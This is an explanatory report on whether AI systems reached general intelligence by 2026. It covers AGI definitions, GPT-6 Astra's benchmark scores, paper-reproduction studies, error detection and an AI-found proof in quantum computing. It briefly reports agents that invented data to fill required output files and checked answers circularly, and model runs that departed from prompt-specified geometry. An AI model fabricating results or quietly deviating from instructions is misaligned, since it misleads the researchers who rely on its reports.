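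Investors may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress, as most forecasters have. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. It found that the general public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress most, and experts less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

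### Schemes for measuring it

Researchers have tried to replace these verdicts with scales. *Levels of AGI*, an influential early example from Google DeepMind in 2023, separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. A general system counts as "emerging" if it is at least as good as an unskilled person, and as "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. The next two levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest, "superhuman", means better than everyone. The paper rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging, so by its definitions a weak form of AGI has existed for several years. It rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts by itself.

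In March 2026 DeepMind researchers, including Legg, published a second scheme in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It divides cognition into ten faculties, among them perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. To count as AGI, a system would have to do as well in every faculty as the median person in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Exceptional ability in one area, such as mathematics, would not make up for a weakness in another, such as memory. Good tests do not yet exist for half of the faculties, so nobody can work out a complete result.

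Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, Marcus among them, had proposed a similar definition in 2025. They take as their standard the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they use a well-established psychological theory of human abilities to divide these into ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
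- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points, and AGI means a score of 100%. The best system in the study, GPT-5, scored 57%, including zero for storing long-term memories. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year before Astra, so its score is of little use in judging the systems of late 2026.

A simpler list comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, which for years has asked its users when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. One unified system would have to pass a Turing test of the kind once used in the Loebner Prize chatbot competition. It would also have to score at least 90% on sentences whose pronouns can be understood only with common sense, and match the top quarter of students on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the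 pages. Finally, it would have to explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. "Weakly" means that the tests are easy compared with full AGI. Maksymenko used "weak AGI" to refer to the need for guidance, so the similar wording is a coincidence.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027, and proposed that success in eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from ordinary ones, such as learning a new video game within hours or following the plot of a film, to writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he had already helped to write the 2025 definition and several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, because very few well-educated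 adults could do eight of the tasks, but the bet dates from 2024, so Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra. AI systems now routinely do one of the harder-sounding tasks, turning proofs written for mathematicians into a form that a computer can check.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two scores

On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society noted that neither Jensen Huang nor Brockman had specified a test for AGI, and compared Astra with tests proposed over decades. Many of the older tests require a body, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. For the Turing test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The available results for Astra were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

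A company whose models can do many things between them does not necessarily have one model that can do them all. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But an internal model stronger than Astra had found it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof.

Astra's most striking result came from the turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the benchmark measures how many moves a player needs as well as whether the player succeeds. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline. In its better runs, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person who succeeded on 96% of the levels.

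The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from two harnesses that treat memory differently. Playing one of these games takes many separate requests to OpenAI's servers, and before each move the model reasons at length in text that outsiders cannot see. ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, does not carry that reasoning over to the next request, so Astra starts each one with only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the provider adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

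ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At "high", where the adapter did best, the gap is 45 points, not 37. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly matters, and Astra solved nearly everything even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, effort matters a great deal, presumably because the model has to repeatedly reconstruct its understanding of the game from notes. Astra therefore seems to have much more trouble retaining what it has worked out under the standard harness than working it out. In the games it solved under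 both, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast.

Whether Astra counts as AGI depends partly on which score is used. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that a test can overstate or understate ability: a horse that reads its trainer's body language may seem to do arithmetic, and a clever test-taker may fail because the procedure is unfamiliar. One can argue that the standard harness handicaps Astra by deleting its thoughts, since human test-takers keep theirs. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, where a model must decide for itself what to write down, and by that standard Astra is not yet AGI.

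When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that even mastering them would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks. The organisation calls Astra a major advance, but not AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet, according to The Next Web (2026).

### The definitions applied to Maksymenko's account

The table sets the system that Maksymenko described, with its need for expert guidance and its doubtful self-consistency, against the main definitions.

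| Standard | Does the system he described meet it? |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad and deep competence, as in one capable person | Yes, if his story is accurate |
| DeepMind 2023, "emerging" level | Yes |
| DeepMind 2023, "competent" level | Cannot be decided |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, better than humans at most valuable work | No |
| Hassabis: the full range of human cognition | No |
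| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: robust, reliable and self-directed | No |
| Legg: what people can typically do | Cannot be decided |
| DeepMind 2026: the human median in all ten faculties | Cannot be decided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten domains | Cannot be decided |
| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | Cannot be decided |
| Metaculus: four specified tests | Cannot be decided |

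The definition in *Nature* fits Maksymenko's claim best, because it requires neither independence nor perfect reliability, the two things he says are missing. Doctoral-level work in more than one field is also close to what Chen and colleagues mean by their expert tier. But by their argument, the leading models had already qualified by February, before his weekend with the agent, so the argument doesn't depend on what the agent found. Readers who reject it will not be persuaded by one more impressive piece of work.

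The three clear failures follow from Maksymenko's own reservations. An agent that depends on expert guidance is not highly autonomous, so it does not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. Hassabis expects AGI to reason consistently, and Maksymenko doubted that the system did. Going back over physics from about 2012 also does not resemble the Einstein test, which requires that the answer appear nowhere in the training material.

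Most of the undecided cases remain so because applying the schemes of Legg, Hendrycks or DeepMind requires knowing what a system is bad at, and Maksymenko mostly told Koetsier what it did well. He didn't say whether it could follow a film, remember a conversation from the previous week or understand why a colleague was upset. ARC Prize's definition would require a record of how quickly the agent learned something new, but a language model could have learned the physics of flat bands long before he asked about it.

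All of these definitions also concern a single system. Maksymenko used Haiqu's software for the genome project but never said what had redone his doctoral work. If two different systems were involved, each may have been good at only one job, and he has little evidence of breadth, just as the Navier–Stokes solution does not count as Astra's. His evidence is better if the same general-purpose model was behind both projects, though two subjects are still a small sample.

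Astra's results cannot fill these gaps, because OpenAI released Astra after Maksymenko made his remark, and an older model found his mistake. Astra's scores do make his conclusion look less eccentric than it did in the summer.

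## What reproducing finished research shows

Maksymenko's evidence for weak AGI is that an agent redid a project he had finished more than a decade earlier. How much this reveals about general intelligence depends on which of four abilities the agent used: recalling a published answer, following a known method, detecting an error, or finding something new. A search engine can recall an answer, and an ordinary simulation program can follow a method. Detecting an error requires more than recalling an answer or following a method. Finding something new is harder still, because nobody can tell the agent which approach to take or whether it has succeeded.

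An agent could redo most of a thesis using only recall and a known method. The corrected formula is Maksymenko's evidence that an agent can detect errors. His account gives no evidence that an agent can make discoveries, unless nobody already knew of the correction.

### Why a known answer makes the work easier

The result of a finished project may be in the model's training data, a problem that researchers call contamination. The model may have picked up the result without memorising the paper, because reviews, lecture notes and later papers repeat successful results. Even a vague trace of the result can help an agent choose between two plausible approximations.

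An agent reproducing finished research also starts with a well-posed question. In Maksymenko's field, much of the achievement was seeing that a problem about magnetism could be turned into one about percolation, and an agent that starts from the published work doesn't have to take that step. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity at a debate covered by Physics World, argued that asking questions is the essence of good physics and is still something only people do. Reproducing research can't test that claim, because the question has already been asked.

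A thesis also leaves out most of what went wrong. Half a year of doctoral work usually includes approximations that failed and programs that gave nonsense, but the agent gets only the method that worked. The author also knows what the right answer looks like, so he can stop an agent that is going wrong and recognise when it has succeeded, which is harder to do on an open problem.

Experimenters can remove these advantages. Testing an agent on unpublished work rules out recall, and changing the parameters of a published problem does so at least in part. In the flat-band problem, the published count for two electrons on eight traps is 96. On a three-by-three grid of traps with its edges wrapped around, the same reasoning gives 126, because 18 of the 36 possible pairs touch and have three states each, while the other 18 have four. An agent that had only memorised the eight-trap results could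 not produce that number.

An experimenter who plants mistakes in a paper to test error detection knows exactly what there is to find. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that a system also cannot look up an invented mistake on the web. Repeated runs then show whether a success was luck. Maksymenko has not said how many attempts his agent needed.

### How often agents reproduce a paper

Computational materials science is close to Maksymenko's old field. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 85 numerical claims from ten papers. The papers' original authors had explained how to reproduce the claims. (The lead author is not the Huang of the 111-paper study.) Each agent received a claim and the paper it came from, and for some claims it also received code, data or finished simulation outputs. An AI judge scored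 the attempts from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as success. On a sample of 40 runs that human experts scored separately, the judge's score was within one point of theirs 80% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness had the highest success rate, 53%. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness reached 23%. Success rates ranged from 37% to 71% across the systems when the agents had the original code, data or trained models. When they had to work out the procedure mainly from the paper, the rate was close to zero for every system except the one with Opus.

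The systems usually understood the science even when they failed. Huang and colleagues also tried a system that could read everything but run nothing. It typically understood the claim and the expected result but missed settings that the calculation needed. So it matters a good deal whether Maksymenko gave his agent his old programs and notes or only the text of the thesis, and he has not said which.

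An agent can also match a reported figure without testing the conclusion that the figure was meant to support. One agent in the study reproduced a figure almost exactly but had computed it on a different subset of the data.

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, is a stricter test. It uses 30 physics papers from 11 subfields. Each agent received the text of every paper with a description of the required outputs, and attempted each one three times. The best system, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, scored 34% overall. It got 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the correctness of its code and 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any paper, and some invented data to fill the required files. The test leaves out papers containing only derivations, so it may understate how well an agent would recheck a formula.

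Those models were from early 2026. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested later ones on 93 reproduction tasks in 12 research areas and supplied the specialist simulation software. After each attempt, they deleted the agent's results, reran its programs from scratch and marked only the new output. They keep 81 of the tasks private so that future models cannot train on them, although the papers behind the tasks are public.

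GPT-6 Astra came first, with 59% of the available marks on average, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks. It scored 73% for setting up the scientific model, 69% for running it and 53% for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. On 71 tasks, none of the ten systems reached a full reproduction.

Marks varied widely between fields. Across all the systems, the mean was 34% for radio-frequency filters and 84% for computational materials science, the easiest area. A physicist in Maksymenko's field could therefore get a much better impression of these agents than an antenna engineer would.

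Tests on scientific software give similar results. *AInsteinBench* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Princeton University, tests AI agents on six large scientific programs, including Qiskit, a standard package for programming quantum computers. In most tasks, the agent receives the code as it stood before its maintainers fixed a real bug, and has to write a fix that passes their tests. In others, the agent has to rebuild a working component that the researchers deleted. Agents at the end of 2025 could repair isolated bugs, but struggled when a change involved several files or had to satisfy a physical constraint such as a conservation law. The successes are weaker evidence than the failures, because the real fixes are public and a model might have seen some of them in training.

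### When nobody supplies the paper

The closest thing to a controlled version of Maksymenko's weekend is a test that withholds the paper, such as *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), for which 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The original projects took about 270 days on average, somewhat longer than the half a year Maksymenko's took. The physicists had published the research behind only 18 of the tasks, so recall is less of a worry than in most such tests.

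Each agent starts with a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It then has ten hours to find the relevant literature, choose a method, do the calculations and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every condition the physicist considers essential. To check the marking, the physicists scored their own papers or manuscripts by the same criteria where they could, and these averaged 96%.

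Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra 23%. Both often had the right numbers without passing. All of Opus's numerical results were correct in 46% of its runs. Opus passed 45% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. A physicist who tried each project three times and told people about the best attempt would therefore report success on almost half of them.

The task authors and other physicists then reviewed all 168 runs of one version of Astra. It seldom failed for lack of physics knowledge. The most common weakness, present in 48% of failed runs, was a lack of rigour. A typical form was circular checking, in which an agent tests its answer with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption. In the flat-band problem, for example, an agent that wrongly treated every spin as free might build that assumption into its test program, which would confirm the wrong count.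 The next most common weakness, in 34% of failures, was poor physical intuition. An agent would keep adjusting one part of a calculation when an expert would have seen that the problem was elsewhere.

| Test | What the agent receives | Best system | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, March 2026 | The paper | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues, May 2026 | The paper, sometimes with code or data | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% |
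| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | The paper and simulation software | GPT-6 Astra | 14% |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | A research question, no paper | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% |

Each test has its own threshold for success, so the last column does not rank the tests by difficulty. Read as a ranking, it would imply that withholding the paper makes the physics easier, which seems unlikely.

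Low scores can also result from errors in the test. You et al. found that their own marking had wrongly failed nine of the 168 runs they examined, and they repaired the tasks responsible. They cite another study in which experts re-marked leading physics benchmarks and traced many supposed failures to incorrect reference answers, ambiguous questions or grader mistakes. Even after such corrections, the agents fail most of these longer projects.

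### How well AI finds mistakes

The doctoral story is more impressive as a case of error detection than as a reproduction. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured error detection by planting 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations and general matters, at three levels of severity. They also ran the reviewing systems on unaltered copies to see how often the systems reported errors that were not there.

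The choice of model mattered more than anything else they varied. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. Maksymenko's unnamed model could have performed anywhere between the best and worst of these.

Planted errors may not resemble the ones scientists make. *Tampered ML* (2026) contrasts them with SPOT, a collection of published papers with real errors that led to a correction or retraction. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) takes 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, containing 29 faulty equations or proofs. It reports that a single query to a language model would have caught more than half of those errors before publication. But the errors were already public when the test was run, so a model could have learned about some of them in training.

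Maksymenko's formula would avoid both difficulties. The mistake was real, and as far as anyone knows he never published a correction, so the formula would make an unusually good test case if he released it.

When a system reports errors in nearly everything it reads, its reports are weak evidence that an error exists. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers gave three freely downloadable models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether they contained clear errors. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Both are much weaker than the models Maksymenko could have used, but either would very probably have reported a mistake in his thesis whether or not it contained one.

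### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

In November 2026 an AI system proved a conjecture in the theory of quantum computing, close to Maksymenko's current field. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) settled a question that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. David Turturean works at the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), whose research system found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model.

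The conjecture is about how often a computer has to look at its input. Suppose an algorithm must answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of hidden bits, and its speed is measured only by the number of times it looks at them, called queries. A quantum algorithm can query many positions at once in superposition, and its probability of answering "yes" is always a polynomial in the bits. If it makes *T* queries, the polynomial has degree at most 2*T*, meaning that no term multiplies more than 2*T* different bits together. Questions about fast quantum algorithms thus become questions about low-degree polynomials whose values stay between 0 and 1.

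Two quantities matter. The variance of the polynomial measures how much its value varies over all possible inputs. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have appreciable influence. Turturean proved that with degree at most *d* and variance at least *ε*, some bit has influence of at least

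(*ε*/*d*)⁷.

A majority vote shows why the degree has to appear in the conjecture. For a vote among 101 bits, the polynomial equals 1 when most of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 1/4, the largest possible, yet a single bit changes the outcome only when the other 100 split evenly, about 8% of the time. With more bits, each one's influence shrinks towards zero. The conjecture allows this because the polynomial for 101 bits has degree 101, and the degree grows with the number of bits. The theorem rules out a polynomial with this much variance in which every bit has so little influence while the degree stays low.

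It follows that a classical computer can simulate the quantum one on most inputs. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial and repeats the process with the resulting polynomial. Each reading reduces the polynomial's variation, until it is almost constant and the computer can output its value. The number of readings grows only as a fixed power of *T*, so for yes-or-no questions about typical random inputs, a quantum computer cannot need exponentially fewer queries than a classical one.

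The result excludes a class of quantum speedups that most experts had not expected to exist. It does not affect quantum algorithms that exploit structure in their input, such as Shor's method for factoring numbers. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) stresses that the result neither refutes quantum advantage nor changes how engineers build quantum computers.

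The system could not have recalled this answer, because nobody knew it. Blanc and colleagues explain in a guide to the proof that an earlier general result guaranteed an influence that shrank exponentially with the degree. At degree 100, *d*⁷ is 10¹⁴, whereas 2ᵈ is about 10³⁰. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recalls persuading the mathematician Terence Tao to spend an hour or two on the problem, and welcomes a newly announced proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, which turned out to be wrong.

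### Who did what, and who checked it

Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that Turturean built the research system, gave it the problem and checked its results. The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The proof drew on older human work, notably by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Its crucial new step was an inequality that depends on a clever pairing of bit strings.

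The proof has also passed Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the ones before. Lean does not check whether the statement proved is the one people care about, so somebody still has to read the theorem and its definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof.

PSI also showed the work to specialists before announcing it. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in four main steps and related each to existing mathematics. They used Anthropic's public models for help and took no payment from either company. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct. Later that month, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gave a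 different proof of the result.

The pace of change surprised even people who follow the subject closely. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper", at least not a good and correct one (quoted in Willison, 2025). Within about 14 months, a model produced the proof of his own conjecture.

PSI's system had fewer of the advantages of a finished project than Maksymenko's agent did. It had no existing answer to recall and no record of which approaches would fail, and Turturean had no earlier solution to compare its work with. But two people had posed the precise question many years before, so Ginsberg's point about asking questions still holds. The system's answer could also be verified by a machine.

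Most of physics lacks such a check. PSI's chief executive, Matt Pines, told reporters that in physics a computed conclusion still has to be confirmed by experiment. The lack of an automatic check probably explains much of the gap between the proof and the low pass rates reported by You and colleagues, whose agents often failed because they could not detect errors in their own answers. A proof checker catches a false step regardless of the model's confidence, whereas in the doctoral story Maksymenko had to look for errors himself.

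### How much the doctoral story can support

Taken alone, the story shows that by mid-2026 an agent could help an expert rework physics he already knew and could catch a real mistake in it. That is a significant ability, and the benchmark evidence makes it easy to believe.

One success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, however, and people are more likely to hear about successes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, passed only 7% of its runs in the test by You and colleagues. If 100 physicists each gave such an agent one old project under those conditions, about seven would have a remarkable success to tell their colleagues about. Maksymenko's agent may well have had an easier task, since he could guide it and perhaps gave it his papers, but stories like his would circulate even if agents failed most of the time.

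Evidence that AI can go beyond finished research has to come from cases like the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. That proof came several months after Maksymenko's remark and used a newer model, so it supports his view of where the technology was heading more than his view of the agent he tried.

Maksymenko could strengthen his evidence with very little work by running the same agent ten times on the chapter with the faulty formula and ten times on a corrected copy, without telling it which was which. The first set of runs would show how often it finds the mistake, and the second how often it reports one that does not exist.

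## How much came from the model, the software and the scientist

When an agent corrects a formula, the credit may belong to the language model, to the software that directs it, or to the person who set the task and judged the answer. Maksymenko has not said how the work was divided in his doctoral story. But Haiqu has published a fairly full account of the division in another project, and other groups have run tests that help separate the three contributions.

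Separating the contributions of the model, the software and the scientist requires controlled comparisons. OpenAI announced in 2026 that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that this was weak evidence of a better model without showing that older models could not have done it. The success might have come from trying many problems until one was solved, from an unusually easy problem, or from better prompts and harnesses. A mathematician had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, to reproduce the disproof. No such comparison exists for Maksymenko's formula.

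### How Haiqu's research system works

Haiqu describes HaiquOS as a platform with three parts. Agents plan the research using quantum theory that the company has collected. A developer kit supplies tools for loading data, shortening quantum programs and reducing the effects of noise. A runtime manages how those programs run on a quantum processor. In a July statement (Haiqu, 2026), the company's chief executive, Givhan, called the product "semi-autonomous", which is close to what Maksymenko meant by "weak".

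Maksymenko co-wrote a paper with Dulal and others that describes QAOS (Quantum Agentic Operating System), which seems to be a research version of the platform's agent layer. He told Koetsier that the software he used for the genome project broke a complex problem into simpler ones before running anything on hardware, which also fits QAOS. He may have used an earlier version.

QAOS is meant to prevent a long project from drifting away from its purpose. Instead of giving one agent the whole job, it divides the work into stages and arranges them as a graph, in which each stage receives the results of particular earlier ones. In the paper's demonstration, the stages were these:

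1. The researcher puts a project brief and any essential papers into a folder that the agents can read but not change.
2. Agents turn the brief into a written problem statement, with the quantity to calculate, a candidate method, the main sources of uncertainty and the limits of the project.
3. Other agents search the literature and judge which published claims are solid enough to rely on.
4. Agents record the useful methods and open questions in a knowledge base, so that later stages need not reread long documents. The researcher approves how it is organised.
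5. An agent interviews the researcher about the direction of the project and what would count as success, and then freezes the answers.
6. Agents propose a few published methods that the new program must be able to reproduce or justify, and the researcher chooses among them.
7. The researcher approves the exact system to simulate. Agents write tests for the program, and then the program.
8. Agents carry out further experiments, for example on a real quantum computer.

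Most stages are organised the same way. An orchestrating agent tracks the stage's goal and assigns limited tasks to specialist agents. Critic agents then check for unsupported claims, missing caveats and irrelevant material. Finally, the stage produces a structured record. Later stages receive only this record, not the conversation that led to it.

This is because a transcript contains abandoned ideas and wrong guesses as well as conclusions, and a model that reads all of it may take up those ideas and guesses again. The drawback is that if the record leaves out a doubt, every stage that relies on the record will miss it.

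The tests come from test-driven development, an established software engineering method in which programmers first write tests that the finished program must pass. Every test fails at first because there is no program yet (the "red" phase). The programmers then write code until all the tests pass (the "green" phase). In QAOS, the agents that write the code may not alter the tests, and the orchestrating agent confirms that the tests are unchanged.

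An agent that writes both the code and the tests can easily build the same mistake into each. You and colleagues often found this circular checking in failed physics projects. Setting the tests in advance makes it harder. In the paper's chemistry problem, for example, a test could require that the calculation contain 20 electrons in 15 orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. If an agent left out the innermost electrons of the two oxygen atoms to save time, the calculation would contain 16 electrons in 13 orbitals and fail the test.

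### A proton between two water molecules

Dulal and colleagues asked QAOS to replace the hardest step of an ordinary chemistry calculation with a quantum algorithm. The calculation was about proton transfer, the hopping of a hydrogen nucleus from one molecule to another, which matters in battery chemistry. QAOS suggested the smallest system in which this happens, the Zundel cation, in which two water molecules share one extra proton.

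If the two oxygen atoms are far enough apart, the proton tends to sit near one or the other and needs energy, called the barrier, to cross the middle. The researchers fixed the oxygens 2.9 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and moved the proton along the straight line between them. At each position, the program let the other atoms settle and then calculated the energy of the electrons. The barrier is the difference between the highest and lowest points of the resulting curve, measured in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

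The electrons are the hard part, because they repel one another and each one's motion depends on all the rest. Chemists have several approximations for this, and QAOS built programs for the main ones:

| Method | How it treats the electrons | Barrier (meV) | Error (meV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full configuration interaction | Includes every possible arrangement | 574 | none |
| Sample-based quantum diagonalisation | Includes arrangements sampled from a quantum circuit | 555 | −19 |
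| Coupled cluster | Corrects an average picture for electrons that move singly and in pairs | 606 | +32 |
| Hartree–Fock | Lets each electron feel only the average of the others | 785 | +211 |
| Density functional theory | Works from the overall density of electrons | 83 | −491 |

Full configuration interaction is the chemists' name for exact diagonalisation, the method that Maksymenko and colleagues used in 2012 to check their count of magnetic states. It is feasible here because the model is small. Ten of the electrons have spin up and ten have spin down, and there are 3,003 ways to put ten electrons into 15 orbitals. Combining the two groups gives 3,003 × 3,003, or about nine million arrangements, which an ordinary computer can handle. The answer is exact only for this simplified set of orbitals and is not the true barrier in water.

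The errors matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on the barrier. At room temperature, the quantum method's error of 19 meV changes the predicted rate by a factor of about two, while the error from density functional theory changes it by a factor of more than 100 million. The brief specified an accuracy of about 10 to 20 meV, which the quantum method only just met.

Sample-based quantum diagonalisation divides the work between a quantum computer and an ordinary one. A quantum circuit, here with 30 qubits (one for each combination of orbital and spin), prepares an approximate state of the molecule. Each measurement of that state gives one arrangement of the electrons, and the researchers took a million measurements at every position of the proton. The ordinary computer then solves for the energy using only the measured arrangements, on the assumption that these include the important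 ones.

In the demonstration, an ordinary computer simulated the circuit without any noise, and Dulal and colleagues did not run the hardware stage. The 555 meV is therefore evidence that the agents wrote a correct program, but not that the program would work on a present-day quantum machine.

The paper is inconsistent in places about who did what. Its main text credits QAOS with suggesting the quantum method, but the appendix shows that the researchers had put a paper on that method in the input folder at the start. The introduction says QAOS built and ran the whole simulation, while the disclosure at the end says human researchers ran the calculations. Both can be true if people started the programs that the agents had written. People also chose the scientific goal, approved decisions in at least four of the stages, reviewed the code and tests, and checked the results. The language model,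 Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the plans and the code, and Haiqu's software controlled what information the model received and when it had to stop for approval.

### The same model without QAOS

Dulal and colleagues also ran the task five times with plain Claude Sonnet 5 in the harness Claude Code. For each run, they gave the model the same supporting paper and one long prompt. They answered any questions from the model but offered no other guidance.

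All five runs used different geometries. Some let the oxygen atoms move, and some let the proton leave the straight line between them. Three also "froze" the innermost electrons, leaving them out of the detailed calculation, although the prompt specified the full electronic space. Every run produced an energy curve, but the curves described different problems, so nobody could properly compare them.

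The program runs and its output looks plausible, so only someone who checks the output against the instructions will notice these mistakes. Freezing the inner electrons may have had little effect on the barrier. Chemists do this routinely because these electrons sit close to the nucleus and barely respond to what happens outside. Moving the oxygens is probably more serious, since the barrier depends strongly on the distance between them.

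This is thin evidence for QAOS. The test covers one task and compares five plain runs, all at medium reasoning effort, with a single QAOS result. Five independent QAOS projects might also have differed from one another. Sonnet 5 is a mid-tier model, below Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Haiqu was testing its own product, although the paper describes itself as a demonstration and the comparison as limited.

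The prompt was also confusing. It opens with a description of a larger project and instructions to search for the easiest reaction path and use an "active space", a detailed treatment of only some of the electrons. Later instructions are to skip both and keep all the electrons. A careful reader would follow the later, more specific instructions, but the contradiction may explain some of the frozen electrons.

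The prompt also doesn't name the set of orbitals. It doesn't require the proton to stay on the straight line, so a run that let the proton move sideways arguably broke no instruction. But the prompt does specify two fixed water molecules 2.9 ångströms apart, so a run that moved the oxygens broke an instruction.

QAOS had a chance to clear up these ambiguities because it interviewed the researcher and asked for approval before writing any code. So the comparison changed both the software and the amount of human guidance. Asking the right questions is a merit in a research system, but a fairer test would add a third group, in which plain Sonnet 5 received the plan that QAOS and the researcher had agreed on. If those runs kept to the plan, most of the benefit came from having a clear plan, which a chemist could have written alone. If they still drifted, the benefit came from the locked tests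 and the critics.

### Stronger models and a different kind of mistake

A study from Pasqal, a French company that builds quantum processors from individually controlled atoms, suggests that better models have not yet made all this structure unnecessary. In *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows*, Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 to take three projects from a published document to a real machine. Three of the four authors work for Pasqal and the fourth for an investment firm, Quantonation Ventures, so they too were testing a system they would like to succeed, but they were frank about where it failed.

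Their workflow is simpler than QAOS. An agent reads the source and writes a specification of the experiment, which the researcher can inspect and change. It then converts the specification into a sequence of laser pulses and simulates the result once under ideal conditions and once with the machine's known noise. The experiment goes to the QPU only after these simulations.

The first project repeated a 2019 experiment by Keesling and colleagues, who arranged 51 atoms in a line and used a laser to excite some of them. Because an excited atom stops its near neighbours from being excited, the atoms fall into regular patterns, with every second, third or fourth one excited. Dalyac and colleagues asked the agent for the pattern of every third atom, knowing that their machine could not produce it. The agent looked up the machine's specifications and worked out that the laser would have to drive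 the atoms too weakly for the process to finish in the time allowed. It correctly concluded that the machine could produce the pattern of every second atom.

Within an hour, and after only three messages from the researcher, jobs were running on the quantum hardware. The results from rings of 56 and 96 atoms agreed with the 2019 data within statistical error. The researcher, not the agent, thought of bending the line into a ring, which removes the effects of the ends, and of using a second, larger machine.

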